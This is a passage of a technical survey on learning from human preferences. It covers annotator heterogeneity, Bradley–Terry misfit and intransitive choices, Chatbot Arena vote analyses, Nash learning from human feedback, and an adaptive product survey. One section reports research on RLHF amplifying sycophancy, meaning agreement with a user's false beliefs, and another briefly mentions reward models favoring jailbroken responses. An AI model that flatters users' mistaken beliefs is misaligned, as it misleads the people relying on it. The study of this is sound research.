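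Shirali and colleagues also tested the unanimous-vote method by fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on chatbot data, with simulated annotators who preferred long, short or medium-length text. Reward models trained on anonymous labels agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, compared with 93.9% for those trained on unanimous labels. For DPO, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. To get a unanimous label for every pair, they drew new simulated votes until all three types agreed, which would be expensive or impossible with people. They suggest training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, which uses all the data but needs more computation and memory.

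When engineers don't know the types, they can still look for signs of disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method estimates a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. It detected the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in the combined dataset without labels distinguishing the two. Penalizing responses with uncertain scores also made the reward model much less likely to favor jailbroken responses, which a chatbot gives when a user has tricked it into ignoring its safety training.

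### Annotators who differ in noise

Annotators can also want the same things but differ in how consistently they choose. Suppose half of the annotators are four times as precise as the other half, with $\mu = 2$ and $\mu = 0.5$. A single Bradley–Terry fit turns true gaps of 1 and 4 into about 1.1 and 2.8. If both kinds of annotator compare every pair equally often, the fit still ranks the options correctly but gets the gaps between them wrong.

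Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, borrow a model of this from choice analysis. An annotator with characteristics $x$, such as age or education, chooses response 1 over response 0 with probability

$$\sigma\big(s(x)\,[\,r_1-r_0\,]\big).$$

The reward is the same for everyone, and the scale $s(x)$ measures how reliably an annotator follows it. An annotator with a scale of zero answers at random, and one with a negative scale tends to choose the worse response. The fitting procedure alternates between improving the reward and improving the scale. Part of the scale function must be known in advance, because choices depend only on the product of scale and reward.

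Liu and colleagues prove that the squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ comparisons, if the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features and the procedure starts close enough to the true parameters. They also derive confidence intervals for the parameters. In simulations with 200 to 600 comparisons, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true values 94.8% to 95.8% of the time. The simulated choices followed the model exactly, so this confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that real annotators differ only in how noisy their choices are.

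If people also differ in taste, the model can treat a minority's preferences as carelessness. Suppose low-income students consistently choose information about the Pell Grant and most other users don't. If income is among the characteristics and most of the comparisons are on topics where the groups disagree, the best fit may give low-income students a small or even negative scale. Training would then discount their answers, or count them as evidence for the opposite preference.

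### Response times

In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) propose measuring strength of preference by how long each choice takes. Their method needs only one choice per person, and the choices can be anonymous.

It relies on the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to describe quick decisions between two options. Evidence starts at zero and changes at random over time, with an average drift $v$ equal to the person's utility gap. The person chooses one option when the evidence reaches a threshold $b$ and the other when it reaches $-b$. A larger gap makes the evidence reach a threshold sooner, and a higher threshold makes the person slower and more accurate. If we ignore decision times, the probability of choosing the first option is $\sigma(2bv)$, so a Bradley–Terry model describes the choices.

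In the earlier example of the provocative response, with a threshold of 1, people who slightly prefer the response have a drift of 0.25 and take 0.98 time units on average to choose. Those who find it offensive have a drift of −5.25 and take 0.19. We can infer how strongly the second group feels from how fast it answers, but not from its choices alone.

The estimator turns each answer into a signed number. Let $z$ be +1 if the person chose the first option and −1 otherwise, and let $t$ be the response time. Echenique and colleagues derive a weight $w_b(t)$ for which

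$$\mathbb{E}\big[z\,w_b(t)\mid v\big]=v$$

for every drift $v$. The average of $z\,w_b(t)$ over all the answers is therefore an unbiased estimate of the average drift, however people's preferences differ. For very fast answers the weight is close to $b/t - 1/b$, so it mostly reflects distance divided by time, or speed. With a threshold of 1, an answer after 0.2 time units has a weight of 4.0, one after 0.5 has a weight of 1.0, and one after 2 has a weight of only 0.004.

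The threshold is also unknown, but very fast answers contain information about it, since they are rarer when the threshold is high. The basic estimate is

$$\hat b=-\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\lambda}}\,\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-\lambda t_i}\Big),$$

where a large $\lambda$ makes the sum depend almost entirely on the fastest answers. Combining estimates at two values of $\lambda$ reduces the bias. For responses with known features, an ordinary regression of the signed numbers on the feature differences then gives the population's average weights. If the model is right, this estimate converges to the truth and the distortion falls to 1.

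In simulations, the error of a Bradley–Terry fit stopped falling as the data grew, while the new estimator's error kept falling. Echenique and colleagues also used 13,793 choices that Amasino and colleagues collected from 98 participants in 2019. Each choice was between a smaller payment today and a larger one after a delay of up to a year. Echenique and colleagues fitted weights separately to each participant, then tested whether anonymous samples of the choices could recover the average of those weights. They compared only the direction of the weights, since the scale was unknown. With samples of up to 5,000 choices, the cosine similarity to that average leveled off at about 0.993 to 0.994 for the Bradley–Terry fit and reached about 0.998 for the new estimator.

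That is an improvement from about 6.5 degrees to 3.6. The test used only two weights, one for the amount of money and one for the delay, so it measured a single trade-off. The result is encouraging, but the ordinary fit was already close, and choosing between two payments is much simpler than choosing between two essays.

The method also assumes that everyone has the same threshold. Echenique and colleagues prove that if thresholds differ, their basic estimate converges to the lowest threshold in the population, because the least cautious people give most of the very fast answers. The weights are then too small for everyone else. For example, if the estimated threshold is 1, a person with a threshold of 2 and a drift of 4 contributes about 1.3 on average instead of 4. Cautious people would count for less than they should, as inconsistent people do when engineers average Bradley–Terry utilities.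 Engineers can estimate separate thresholds for groups they can observe, such as annotators working on different tasks, but they can't estimate each person's threshold from a single answer.

Reading time also makes the method harder to apply to language models. An annotator may spend two minutes reading two responses and a few seconds deciding, and the model describes only the decision. Echenique and colleagues show how to subtract a reading time that is the same for every answer, but leave reading times that vary at random or between people to future work. They suggest treating the length of a response as another feature that affects the drift. That may help if long responses make the decision itself harder, but it doesn't remove the time spent reading. Standard preference datasets don't record how long annotators took, so nobody can yet test the method on them.

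## When no single score fits the choices

A person with fixed tastes may judge a response differently depending on what it is compared with. Someone choosing between two drafts of a letter looks at the few sentences that differ. If one of those drafts is instead compared with a letter in another style, the choice may depend on tone, which didn't matter between the two drafts. Reward models can't represent this, because they give each response to a prompt one score that applies in every comparison.

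### Transitivity and independence

If every option has one score, majority preferences can't form a cycle. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) defines the mildest form of this requirement. Under weak stochastic transitivity, if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at least half the time. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) adds a moderate and a strong form. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, the weak form requires A to beat C at least 50% of the time, the moderate form at least 60% and the strong form at least 80%.

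Any model with one score per option and one increasing link implies the strong form, because A's lead over C is at least as large as either A's lead over B or B's lead over C. The long essay in the earlier example, which doubled the noise in all its comparisons, broke the strong form but not the moderate one. A violation of the weak form is more serious, because no set of scores can then put the majority's choice ahead in every pair, even if the amount of noise varies between pairs.

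Luce started from the axiom of independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the odds of choosing A over B stay the same when other options join or leave the menu. In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu objected with an example about two recordings of the same piece of music, which later writers retold with buses. Suppose half the commuters drive and half take a red bus, and the company then paints half its buses blue. Under independence, the odds between the car and the red bus stay even, and the two colors are equally popular, so only a third of commuters would now drive. But drivers have no reason to switch because of the paint. If half still drive and a quarter take each color, the odds of the car over the red bus have doubled.

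### Multiplying odds around a triple

Annotators who see two responses at a time can't reveal how a third would change their choice, so pairwise data don't test independence directly. They do test one of its consequences. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds of A over B are $e^{r_A-r_B}$. Multiplying the odds around three responses makes every score cancel:

$$\frac{P(A\succ B)}{P(B\succ A)}\cdot\frac{P(B\succ C)}{P(C\succ B)}\cdot\frac{P(C\succ A)}{P(A\succ C)}=e^{(r_A-r_B)+(r_B-r_C)+(r_C-r_A)}=1 .$$

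Conversely, *Attention Limited Reward Learning* proves that if the odds multiply to 1 around every closed loop of comparisons, some set of Bradley–Terry scores reproduces all the choice probabilities. When the data include every pair, checking the loops of three items is enough.

A product other than 1 rules out Bradley–Terry but not necessarily a single score. For the annotators who answered at random 20% of the time, the product around the triple with utility gaps of 1, 1 and 2 is about 1.15. A single utility function underlies their choices, but Bradley–Terry fails because it uses the wrong link function to convert utility gaps into choice probabilities.

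The test also needs comparisons that form a loop, such as A with B, B with C, and A with C. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, prove that without a loop their tests can't detect misfit in comparisons with numerical outcomes, such as winning margins. The same problem affects choices, as in the earlier example where the engineers compared only A with B and B with C. A dataset with only two responses per prompt has no loops within a prompt, however many annotators judge each pair.

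### Four responses to a mistaken user

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives an example where the test fails badly. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user's beliefs even when they are false. In the example, responses a and b agree with a user's false belief, and c and d correct it. The base policy produces a, b, c and d with probabilities of 10%, 50%, 30% and 10%. Shapira and colleagues invented the choice shares and fitted Bradley–Terry rewards to them as if the data were unlimited. The last column follows from those rewards.

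| Pair | Share choosing the first response | Share implied by the fitted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 49.1% | 43% |
| a over c | 41.4% | 40% |
| a over d | 12.6% | 50% |
| b over c | 35.6% | 47% |
| b over d | 98.0% | 58% |
| c over d | 5.6% | 60% |

The odds of b over d are 49, and the odds of d over a are about 6.9. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds of b over a would be the product of these, about 340, so 99.7% of people would choose b. The stated share is 50.9%, or odds of about 1.04. A different link function wouldn't help, because the majority choices form a cycle: 98% choose b over d, 94% choose d over c, and 64% choose c over b.

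Shapira and colleagues use the example to show a limit of their theory about when RLHF makes a policy more sycophantic. In that theory, weak optimization increases sycophancy on a prompt if the agreeing responses have a higher average fitted reward than the correcting ones. When Bradley–Terry holds, this reward gap equals the average log-odds of choosing an agreeing response over a correcting one, so engineers could infer its sign from the choices. In the example, the average log-odds are +0.316, which favors agreement, but the average reward gap is −0.066. Engineers relying on the log-odds would expect training to make the policy more sycophantic, but training on these rewards would make it slightly less so.

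The two averages differ because log-odds heavily weight near-certain wins. b's win over d alone adds 0.81 to the average. A Bradley–Terry fit instead reproduces win totals, and the agreeing responses win only 48.4% of their comparisons with the correcting ones. The fit also ranks c first, although 94% of people would choose d over c.

If the misfit is small enough, the sign of the log-odds is still reliable. Let $B$ be the average log-odds and $\varepsilon$ the average error in the model's choice probabilities for pairs of one agreeing and one correcting response. If all those probabilities, true and fitted, lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, Shapira and colleagues prove that

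$$\text{average reward gap}\;\ge\; B-\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)} .$$

In the example, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.17 and $\delta$ is 0.02, so the subtracted term is about 8.8 and the bound is useless. The example proves that a fitted reward can reverse the direction of a bias, but it doesn't show how often this happens with real annotators.

### Context effects

Consumers' preferences can depend on which other options are available. The best-known case is the attraction effect, which Joel Huber and colleagues reported in 1982. When people are choosing between A and B, adding a decoy that is clearly worse than A, but not clearly worse than B, can make them choose A more often. In the related compromise effect, an option becomes more popular when adding a more extreme option makes it the middle choice.

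Both effects violate independence. In any random utility model where the menu doesn't affect utilities, including mixed logit, adding an option can't increase an existing option's share of all choices. A decoy that increases A's share therefore contradicts all of these models too. Decoys can't affect annotators who see just two responses, but they might affect those who rank several at once before engineers split the ranking into pairs.

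Similarity between options also affects pairwise choices. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) explains that people compare near-copies on the few details that differ, so the better one wins more often than its overall score implies. In a random utility model, this happens when similar options have correlated errors, because much of the noise cancels in the comparison. If the errors are normal with correlation $\rho$, the utility gap counts for $1/\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times as much as it would with independent errors.

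Bakshi and colleagues also tested menus of three answers, with language models as judges. When they pooled choices across prompts, a near-copy took votes mostly from the answer it resembled, as the bus example predicts. The log-odds shifted by 0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16), enough to turn an even split into 52.5% to 47.5%. Within a single prompt the shift was smaller, and it was clear for only two of the four judges.

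### Human votes on language models

The largest test on human choices uses Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous language models. The site's leaderboard gives each model one Bradley–Terry score. Bakshi and colleagues analyzed 1.8 million votes on 129 models from April 2023 to August 2024, and allowed the same score gap to count for more in some pairs than in others:

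$$P(i\succ j)=\sigma\big(k_{ij}\,(s_i-s_j)\big).$$

They left out tied votes, set the multiplier $k$ to 1 for unrelated models, and estimated it for three kinds of related models. They then repeated the analysis on a smaller set of votes from 2025.

| Relation between the models | Multiplier, 2023–2024 | 95% interval | Multiplier, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 | 1.24 |
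| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 | 1.15 |
| Other models from the same lab | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 | 1.17 |

A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted 55% majority to 57% and a 70% majority to 76%. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while the two models' results against shared opponents imply 60.3%. The 2025 estimates jointly differ from 1, but the interval for each relation alone reaches or nearly reaches 1.

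The size of the effect depends on how one treats ties. Voters called a tie in 44% of contests between versions of the same model and in 35% of contests between unrelated models. Counting each tie as half a win lowers the three multipliers for 2023–2024 to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. The effect remained in most of the other checks, including those that used separate scores for each week or only English prompts.

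*Attention Limited Reward Learning* also finds that a single score does not fit Arena votes. It splits the log-odds into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic part that they cannot, and finds that the cyclic part exceeds sampling noise. The paper attributes the misfit to limited attention, which makes hidden differences look small. Bakshi and colleagues point out that limited attention would make choices less decisive when the options are hard to tell apart, but choices between near-copies are more decisive.

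Choices can have a circulating part without any majority cycle, and even when there is a cycle, the best option may be outside it. In one set of Arena conversations, *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that GPT-4 beat every other selected model more than half the time, although the models didn't form a consistent overall order. Someone who only wanted the best model could ignore the inconsistencies among the others.

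All this evidence concerns scores for whole language models, averaged over many prompts and voters. A model that is better at code and worse at poetry can produce inconsistent averages even if each answer has one score. Bakshi and colleagues found that giving models separate scores for 20 topics didn't remove the effect, but such broad topics can't capture every difference between prompts. The researchers only hypothesize that the effect extends to reward models. This is plausible because engineers often compare two responses from the same policy, which are usually very similar.

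### Cycles from noise, pooling and AI judges

Counting cycles in raw labels exaggerates the problem. If annotators are indifferent among three responses and label each pair once, a quarter of the triples will form a cycle by chance. Even when Bradley–Terry is exactly right and the true majorities are 70%, 70% and 84%, single labels form a cycle 15% of the time.

The opposite mistake is to treat the absence of a significant violation as proof of transitivity. Toyoda proposes a test whose null hypothesis is that weak transitivity fails, so transitivity is confirmed only if the data reject that hypothesis. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C in exactly 60% of comparisons each, the test needs about 105 comparisons of each pair to confirm transitivity at the 5% level. With 55% majorities, it needs about 420. Typical preference datasets have only one or two labels per pair, which is far too few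 for this test.

Pooling choices from people who are each consistent can also create cycles. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) drew random mixtures of the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6% of the mixtures produced a majority cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a single language model's choices may likewise look circular because its repeated answers come from several coherent orderings.

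Most published cycle rates for language-model responses come from AI judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) assembled 1.3 million human preferences between long answers but measured transitivity only for AI judges. GPT-4o violated it in 4.7% of cases, Llama-4 in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5 in 15.3%. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4-Turbo's violations generally increased as the models it compared became closer in quality. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo violated transitivity more often, perhaps because it couldn't tell good answers from bad ones and relied on biases instead. These rates matter to engineers who train on AI labels, but they aren't estimates of human inconsistency.

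### What richer features can't fix

A larger reward model can learn a more complicated score, but no score can fit a cycle. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, separate this problem from the limits of the network. In their reward model, responses with identical features get the same score. Let $\bar p$ be the true share of people who choose one response over another, and let $\tilde p$ be the average of such shares over all pairs that the features can't distinguish. The loss above the lowest possible level is then exactly

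$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,\tilde p)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\tilde p\,\|\,\sigma(r_i-r_j)\big)\big].$$

The first term, the embedding loss, comes from differences that the features miss. The second, the agreement cost, comes from shares that the fitted scores can't reproduce.

Dong and colleagues illustrate this with three responses. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each two thirds of the time, so the odds around the loop multiply to 8. If the features distinguish all three responses, the embedding loss is zero, but the best available scores are all equal and the agreement cost is about 0.038. If the features merge the first and third responses, every averaged share becomes 50% and equal scores fit perfectly. The embedding loss is then 0.038, and better features would only move that loss into the agreement cost.

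More generally, Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on the excess loss that holds if the fitted probabilities are no more extreme than $\tilde p$:

$$2e+\tfrac12\,\ell_\delta^2\,\bar P_\delta,\qquad \ell_\delta=\log\frac{1+2\delta}{1-2\delta}.$$

Here $e$ is the average squared difference between $\bar p$ and $\tilde p$, and $\bar P_\delta$ is a weighted frequency of cycles in which every majority is at least $\delta$ above one half. As features become finer, $e$ can't increase and the guaranteed minimum for $\bar P_\delta$ can't decrease. Similar results hold for DPO.

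Dong and colleagues tested this on simulated choices, joke ratings, sushi rankings, and human preferences between chatbot dialogues. In the simulations and the joke and sushi data, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the number of feature dimensions grew. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, and they conclude that the richest representation can be worse than a simpler one.

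However, finer features that only add distinctions can't raise the lowest achievable total loss, because a reward model can still give equal scores to responses that the coarser features merged. Any increase must come from restrictions on the scores, imperfect fitting, or features that don't simply add distinctions. The decomposition is still exact, so better features can't remove the part of the loss that cycles cause.

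### Scoring pairs and playing games

A general preference model avoids the problem by scoring pairs of responses. As *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) explains, it sets the probability of choosing $y$ over $y'$ to $\sigma(s(y,y'))$ and requires only that $s(y,y')=-s(y',y)$. One simple version places each response at a point in a plane and computes

$$s(y,y')=u_1v_2-u_2v_1,$$

where $(u_1,u_2)$ and $(v_1,v_2)$ are the two points. Three points evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1 then form a cycle in which each response beats the next 70% of the time.

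Such a model predicts choices but doesn't rank responses, so engineers need another objective. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats training as a game between two policies. Each produces a response, and a policy's payoff is the probability that people choose its response. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, give the solution when both policies pay a KL penalty. In the notation used for RLHF, it is

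$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,\exp\Big(\beta\sum_{y'}\pi^*(y')\,P(y\succ y')\Big).$$

The RLHF solution has the same form, but uses the fitted reward instead of the sum. The sum is the response's average win rate against the policy's own responses, so the mix of responses it is compared against no longer depends on which pairs the engineers collected. The engineers still need a preference model that is accurate for the responses the policy produces.

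In the four-response example, the Nash policy without a KL penalty produces b 42% of the time, c 45%, d 13%, and never a. No other policy can beat it more than half the time. A policy that maximized the fitted reward would always produce c, and a policy that always produced d would beat it 94% of the time. When one response beats every other, the Nash policy without a penalty always produces that response.

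This robustness has drawbacks. The Nash policy would endorse the user's false belief 42% of the time and correct it 58% of the time, so two people asking the same question could get opposite answers. Engineers also lose the single score they could use to rank a batch of responses. Horwitz and colleagues note that because Nash learning still maximizes an average, it can't distinguish a broadly acceptable response from one that some people strongly prefer and others strongly reject, if their expected win rates are the same. They propose replacing the average with a measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes.

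Defenders of a single score can reply that the violations are too small to justify these drawbacks, and the Arena results partly support them. On new votes, plain scores left the odds between related models about 9% too close to even. A correction with four to six parameters roughly halved that error but hardly changed the order of the leaderboard. General preference models barely improved predictions of new votes.

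Evidence from games suggests that whether a single score fits depends on the domain. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) estimated that 70% of player triples in the video game StarCraft II violate stochastic transitivity. A model that allows such violations predicted 76.6% of winners, compared with 71.3% for Bradley–Terry. In tennis, Bradley–Terry did slightly better, predicting 65.8% of winners compared with 65.2%.

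A stable leaderboard shows that one score can rank whole systems well, but not that a reward model assigns the right score differences between individual responses. If near-copies of a response are easier to compare than less similar responses, a reward model can overstate the differences between the near-copies relative to other differences, even when it ranks them correctly.

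## A survey method that assumes no utility formula

Many of the errors described so far arise from fitting a utility model to people's choices. A company that only wants to know which product to make could try to skip that step. *Nonparametric Discrete Choice Experiments with Machine Learning Guided Adaptive Design* (Yin, Gao and colleagues, 2023) proposes the Gradient-based Survey, which never estimates what a feature is worth. The survey keeps a probability for each feature, uses those probabilities to generate the next comparison, and adjusts them after every answer until they settle on one product.

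Yin and colleagues say the survey is robust to misspecification because it needs no formula for utility. If nonparametric adaptive questioning avoids the errors of fitted choice models, this survey should avoid them.

### One question and one update

Each product either has or lacks each of $K$ features. The current probability of including feature $k$ is $\pi_k=\sigma(\phi_k)$, where $\phi_k$ is an adjustable number and $\sigma$ is the logistic curve. For each question, the computer draws a random number $u_k$ between 0 and 1 for each feature and uses the same draws to build two products. Product 1 has feature $k$ if $u_k>1-\pi_k$, and product 2 has it if $u_k<\pi_k$. Both products have the feature with probability $\pi_k$, but they tend to contrast because high draws favor including it in product 1 and low draws favor including it in product 2.

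The respondent chooses one. Let $Y$ be 1 for product 1 and 0 for product 2. The update is

$$\phi_k\;\leftarrow\;\phi_k+\eta\,(2Y-1)\big(u_k-\tfrac12\big),$$

where the step size $\eta$ sets how far one answer can move the probabilities.

Suppose a café uses the survey to design a coffee with three possible additions. With a step size of 1, which is large but keeps the arithmetic simple, one question might go as follows:

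| | Sugar | Syrup | Milk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current probability | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Random draw | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| In coffee 1? | Yes | No | Yes |
| In coffee 2? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Change in $\phi$ if the customer picks coffee 1 | +0.30 | −0.20 | +0.10 |
| New probability | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.91 |

Sugar becomes more likely because only the chosen coffee contains it, and syrup becomes less likely because only the rejected coffee does. If the customer had picked coffee 2, the changes would have had the opposite signs, giving new probabilities of 0.43, 0.65 and 0.89.

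Both coffees contain milk, so the customer's choice gives no information about it, yet milk's probability changes too. These pushes average out to zero over many questions, but they add noise. While milk's probability is 0.9, both coffees contain it in 80% of questions, and each of those questions randomly moves its $\phi$ up or down by as much as 0.4.

*DisARM* (Dong, Mnih and Tucker, 2020) removes this noise from the general technique behind the update. It replaces each random draw with the average of all the draws that would have produced the same pair of products. In the café example, the changes would then be +0.25 for sugar, −0.30 for syrup and exactly zero for milk. Yin and colleagues cite *DisARM* but use the noisier rule.

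### Why uncertain features come up more often

A question can tell the survey something about a feature only if the two products differ in it. With the mirrored draws, that happens with probability

$$1-|2\pi_k-1| .$$

A feature with a probability of 0.5 is therefore in exactly one of the two products every time, compared with half of the time if the products were drawn independently. At 0.6 the products differ in the feature in 80% of questions, at 0.9 in 20%, and at 0.99 in only 2%. The mirrored draws thus concentrate the questions on features the survey has not yet settled, which Yin and colleagues consider the right way to learn the most from each question.

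A probability near 0.5, though, can mean either that the survey has included few questions about a feature so far or that it has included many about a feature nobody cares about. In the second case, the answers push the probability up as often as down, so the survey can keep wasting questions on that feature.

A questionnaire can leave out features that both products share, which Yin and colleagues expect to make the choice easier. This is true late in the survey, but at the start, if all the probabilities are near 0.5, the two products differ in nearly every feature. With 100 features, the first respondents would have to weigh close to 100 differences at once. Real people would probably look at a few and ignore the rest.

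### From market share to a single choice

The survey's stated goal is market share, the proportion of people who would choose a product $Z$ over a baseline $Z_0$, such as a competitor's product. Ten features allow 1,024 products and 100 features allow about $10^{30}$, so nobody can test them all. Yin and colleagues instead maximize the average share of products drawn at random with the current probabilities:

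$$V(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\phi}\big[P(Z\succ Z_0)\big].$$

This average is highest when all the probability is on the best product, so the goal is still to find that product. Each feature is either present or absent, but $V$ changes smoothly with $\phi$, so the survey can improve $\phi$ in small steps along the gradient, the direction in which $V$ rises fastest. Reinforcement learning improves a policy in a similar way.

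With a single feature, let $f(1)$ be the market share with the feature and $f(0)$ the share without it. The gradient is $\pi(1-\pi)[f(1)-f(0)]$. Yin and Zhou (2018), in *ARM*, prove that the average of

$$\big[f(Z_1)-f(Z_2)\big]\big(u-\tfrac12\big)$$

over the random draw $u$ equals this gradient. Suppose $\pi$ is at least one half. The two products then differ with probability $2(1-\pi)$, and when they do, $u$ is on average $\pi/2$ away from one half, on the side that credits the product with the feature. Multiplying the two gives $\pi(1-\pi)$.

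The same formula works for any number of features and needs only two products per step, whereas an exact calculation would need every combination of features. Taking a difference also cancels whatever the two products have in common, which reduces the noise. For one feature and a goal that is never negative, Yin and Zhou prove that the worst-case variance is at most 64% of the standard estimator's. But Dong, Mnih and Tucker found that a simple estimator with two independent draws often did as well or better, so the mirroring may not be essential.

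Estimating the difference $f(Z_1)-f(Z_2)$ in a survey would take two questions, one comparing $Z_1$ with the baseline and one comparing $Z_2$ with it. If the baseline is very weak or very strong, the respondent usually gives the same answer both times, and those answers give no information about the difference. Yin and colleagues therefore ask the respondent to compare $Z_1$ with $Z_2$ directly.

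Under the logit model, one question comparing $Z_1$ with $Z_2$ can stand in for two questions comparing each with a baseline. This follows from a lemma about the cases where the two baseline answers would differ. Suppose a person would choose $Z_1$ over the baseline 80% of the time and $Z_2$ over it 50% of the time. The answers favor only $Z_1$ with probability $0.8\times0.5=0.4$ and only $Z_2$ with probability $0.2\times0.5=0.1$, so when they differ, $Z_1$ wins 80% of the time. Under the logit model, the person would also choose $Z_1$ over $Z_2$ 80% of the time if asked directly.

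The substitution has to account for how often the answers would have differed, which is 50% of the time in this example. The correct update is therefore

$$(2Y-1)\big(u-\tfrac12\big)\,p(A),$$

where $p(A)$ is the probability of differing answers. Nobody knows $p(A)$. Yin and colleagues point out that it is the same for every feature in a question, treat it as a constant, and absorb it into the step size.

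But $p(A)$ varies between questions. If the person would choose $Z_1$ over the baseline 99% of the time and $Z_2$ 96% of the time, $Z_1$ would again beat $Z_2$ in about 80% of direct comparisons, but $p(A)$ would be only 5%. The correct update would then be a tenth as large as before, but the survey's update would stay the same size. When people have different tastes, this error can change which product the survey recommends.

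### Simulated respondents

Yin and colleagues presented the method at the workshop Adaptive Experimental Design and Active Learning in the Real World. They tested it only on simulated respondents, who each made ten choices. They drew the average taste for each feature from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and individual tastes varied around that average with the same standard deviation.

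The simulations used three kinds of utility. The first was linear and added up a person's tastes for the features present. The second also subtracted a random amount between 0 and 2 for each interacting pair of features in the product. Every pair interacted when there were ten features, but only 100 pairs did when there were 100. The third was the output of a neural network trained in advance, the same for everyone.

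Yin and colleagues compared the survey with three methods that fit a model to randomly chosen pairs. One was an ordinary additive logit. Another was a hierarchical Bayes model, which is a form of mixed logit. The third was a neural network with two hidden layers, which assumes no utility formula but does assume the logistic curve, much like a reward model. For ten features, these are the numbers of respondents needed to find the product with the highest average utility:

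| True utility | Gradient-based Survey | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Under 100 | 500 |
| Interacting features | Under 100 | 4,000 |
| Neural network | Under 100 | 2,000 |

When utility was linear, the additive models were correctly specified and did best with few respondents, though the survey nearly matched them at around 70. Under the other two utilities, the additive models chose clearly worse products than the survey did. With interacting features, their choices got worse as the number of respondents grew, which Yin and colleagues attribute to bias replacing random error as the main problem.

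The design of the interactions helps explain this. A feature adds 1 to utility on average, and each pair of features present together subtracts 1. In a randomly drawn product, about four or five of the other nine features are present, so adding one more lowers utility by about 3.5. An additive model with plenty of data would therefore give almost every feature a negative part-worth and recommend a product with no features, although the best product has a few. With little data, random errors sometimes lead the model to include a good feature.

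This is the café's problem with sugar and syrup on a larger scale, and the survey avoids it. As its probabilities change, its questions shift from products with five features to products with one or two, where the answers show that the right feature helps. An additive model fitted to random products has to average over all of them.

The comparison still does not show how much of the survey's advantage comes from dropping the utility formula. The survey used adaptive questions, while the other methods learned from random ones. Yin and colleagues did not test a neural network with adaptive questions or a logit with interaction terms. For ten features, such a logit would need 10 part-worths and 45 interactions, which is not many to estimate from 1,000 choices. The neural network also had a harder task, since it had to learn utilities well enough to find the best of all 1,024 products.

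With 100 features, the survey again found a better product than the additive models did when utility was not linear. Yin and colleagues left out the neural network because searching its predictions for the best of $10^{30}$ products was infeasible. For the same reason, they could not rank the survey's choice among all possible products, so the results do not show that it was the best one. The search took less than half a minute of computing time, but the respondents were simulated, so this excludes the time real people would need to answer.

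An adapted version of the survey recommends a different product to each person. A neural network takes a person's characteristics and returns the probabilities for that person, and each answer updates the network. In the simulation, the two halves of the population had opposite tastes. The adapted survey achieved higher utility than both an additive logit, which could recommend only one product to everyone, and a neural network that personalized the part-worths but still added them up. However, the recorded characteristics were the exponentials of each person's part-worths, so taking logarithms would have recovered the part-worths exactly. A real company knows things like age and past purchases, which are much less informative about people's tastes.

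### The logistic curve in the proof

Yin and colleagues assume no formula for systematic utility, but they do assume that the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution. In econometric terms, the survey is semiparametric because it fixes the link function but not the utility function. Semiparametric Preference Optimization leaves the link function unspecified.

The method depends on the fixed link through the lemma, which holds only if the odds of choosing $Z_1$ over $Z_2$ equal the odds of choosing $Z_1$ over the baseline divided by the odds of choosing $Z_2$ over the baseline. Bradley–Terry requires this of any three options, but it can fail for the respondents who answer at random 20% of the time. If $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ have utilities 2 and 1 above the baseline, the lemma implies from these respondents' choices against the baseline that 65.5% choose $Z_1$ over $Z_2$, but 68.5%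 actually do. The proof also assumes that the errors in a person's two answers about the baseline are independent, which fails if the person's impression of the baseline stays the same from one question to the next.

In practice, the survey depends on the logistic curve less than its proof does. If everyone shares one utility and the better product always wins more than half the time, each question on average moves the differing features toward the better product, whatever the exact curve. The wrong curve changes the step sizes and the relative weight of different questions, but a product that is better than all its single-feature variations remains a stable end point. This tolerance arises because the survey, like the maximum score estimator, needs only the direction of each majority.

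### What the updates climb

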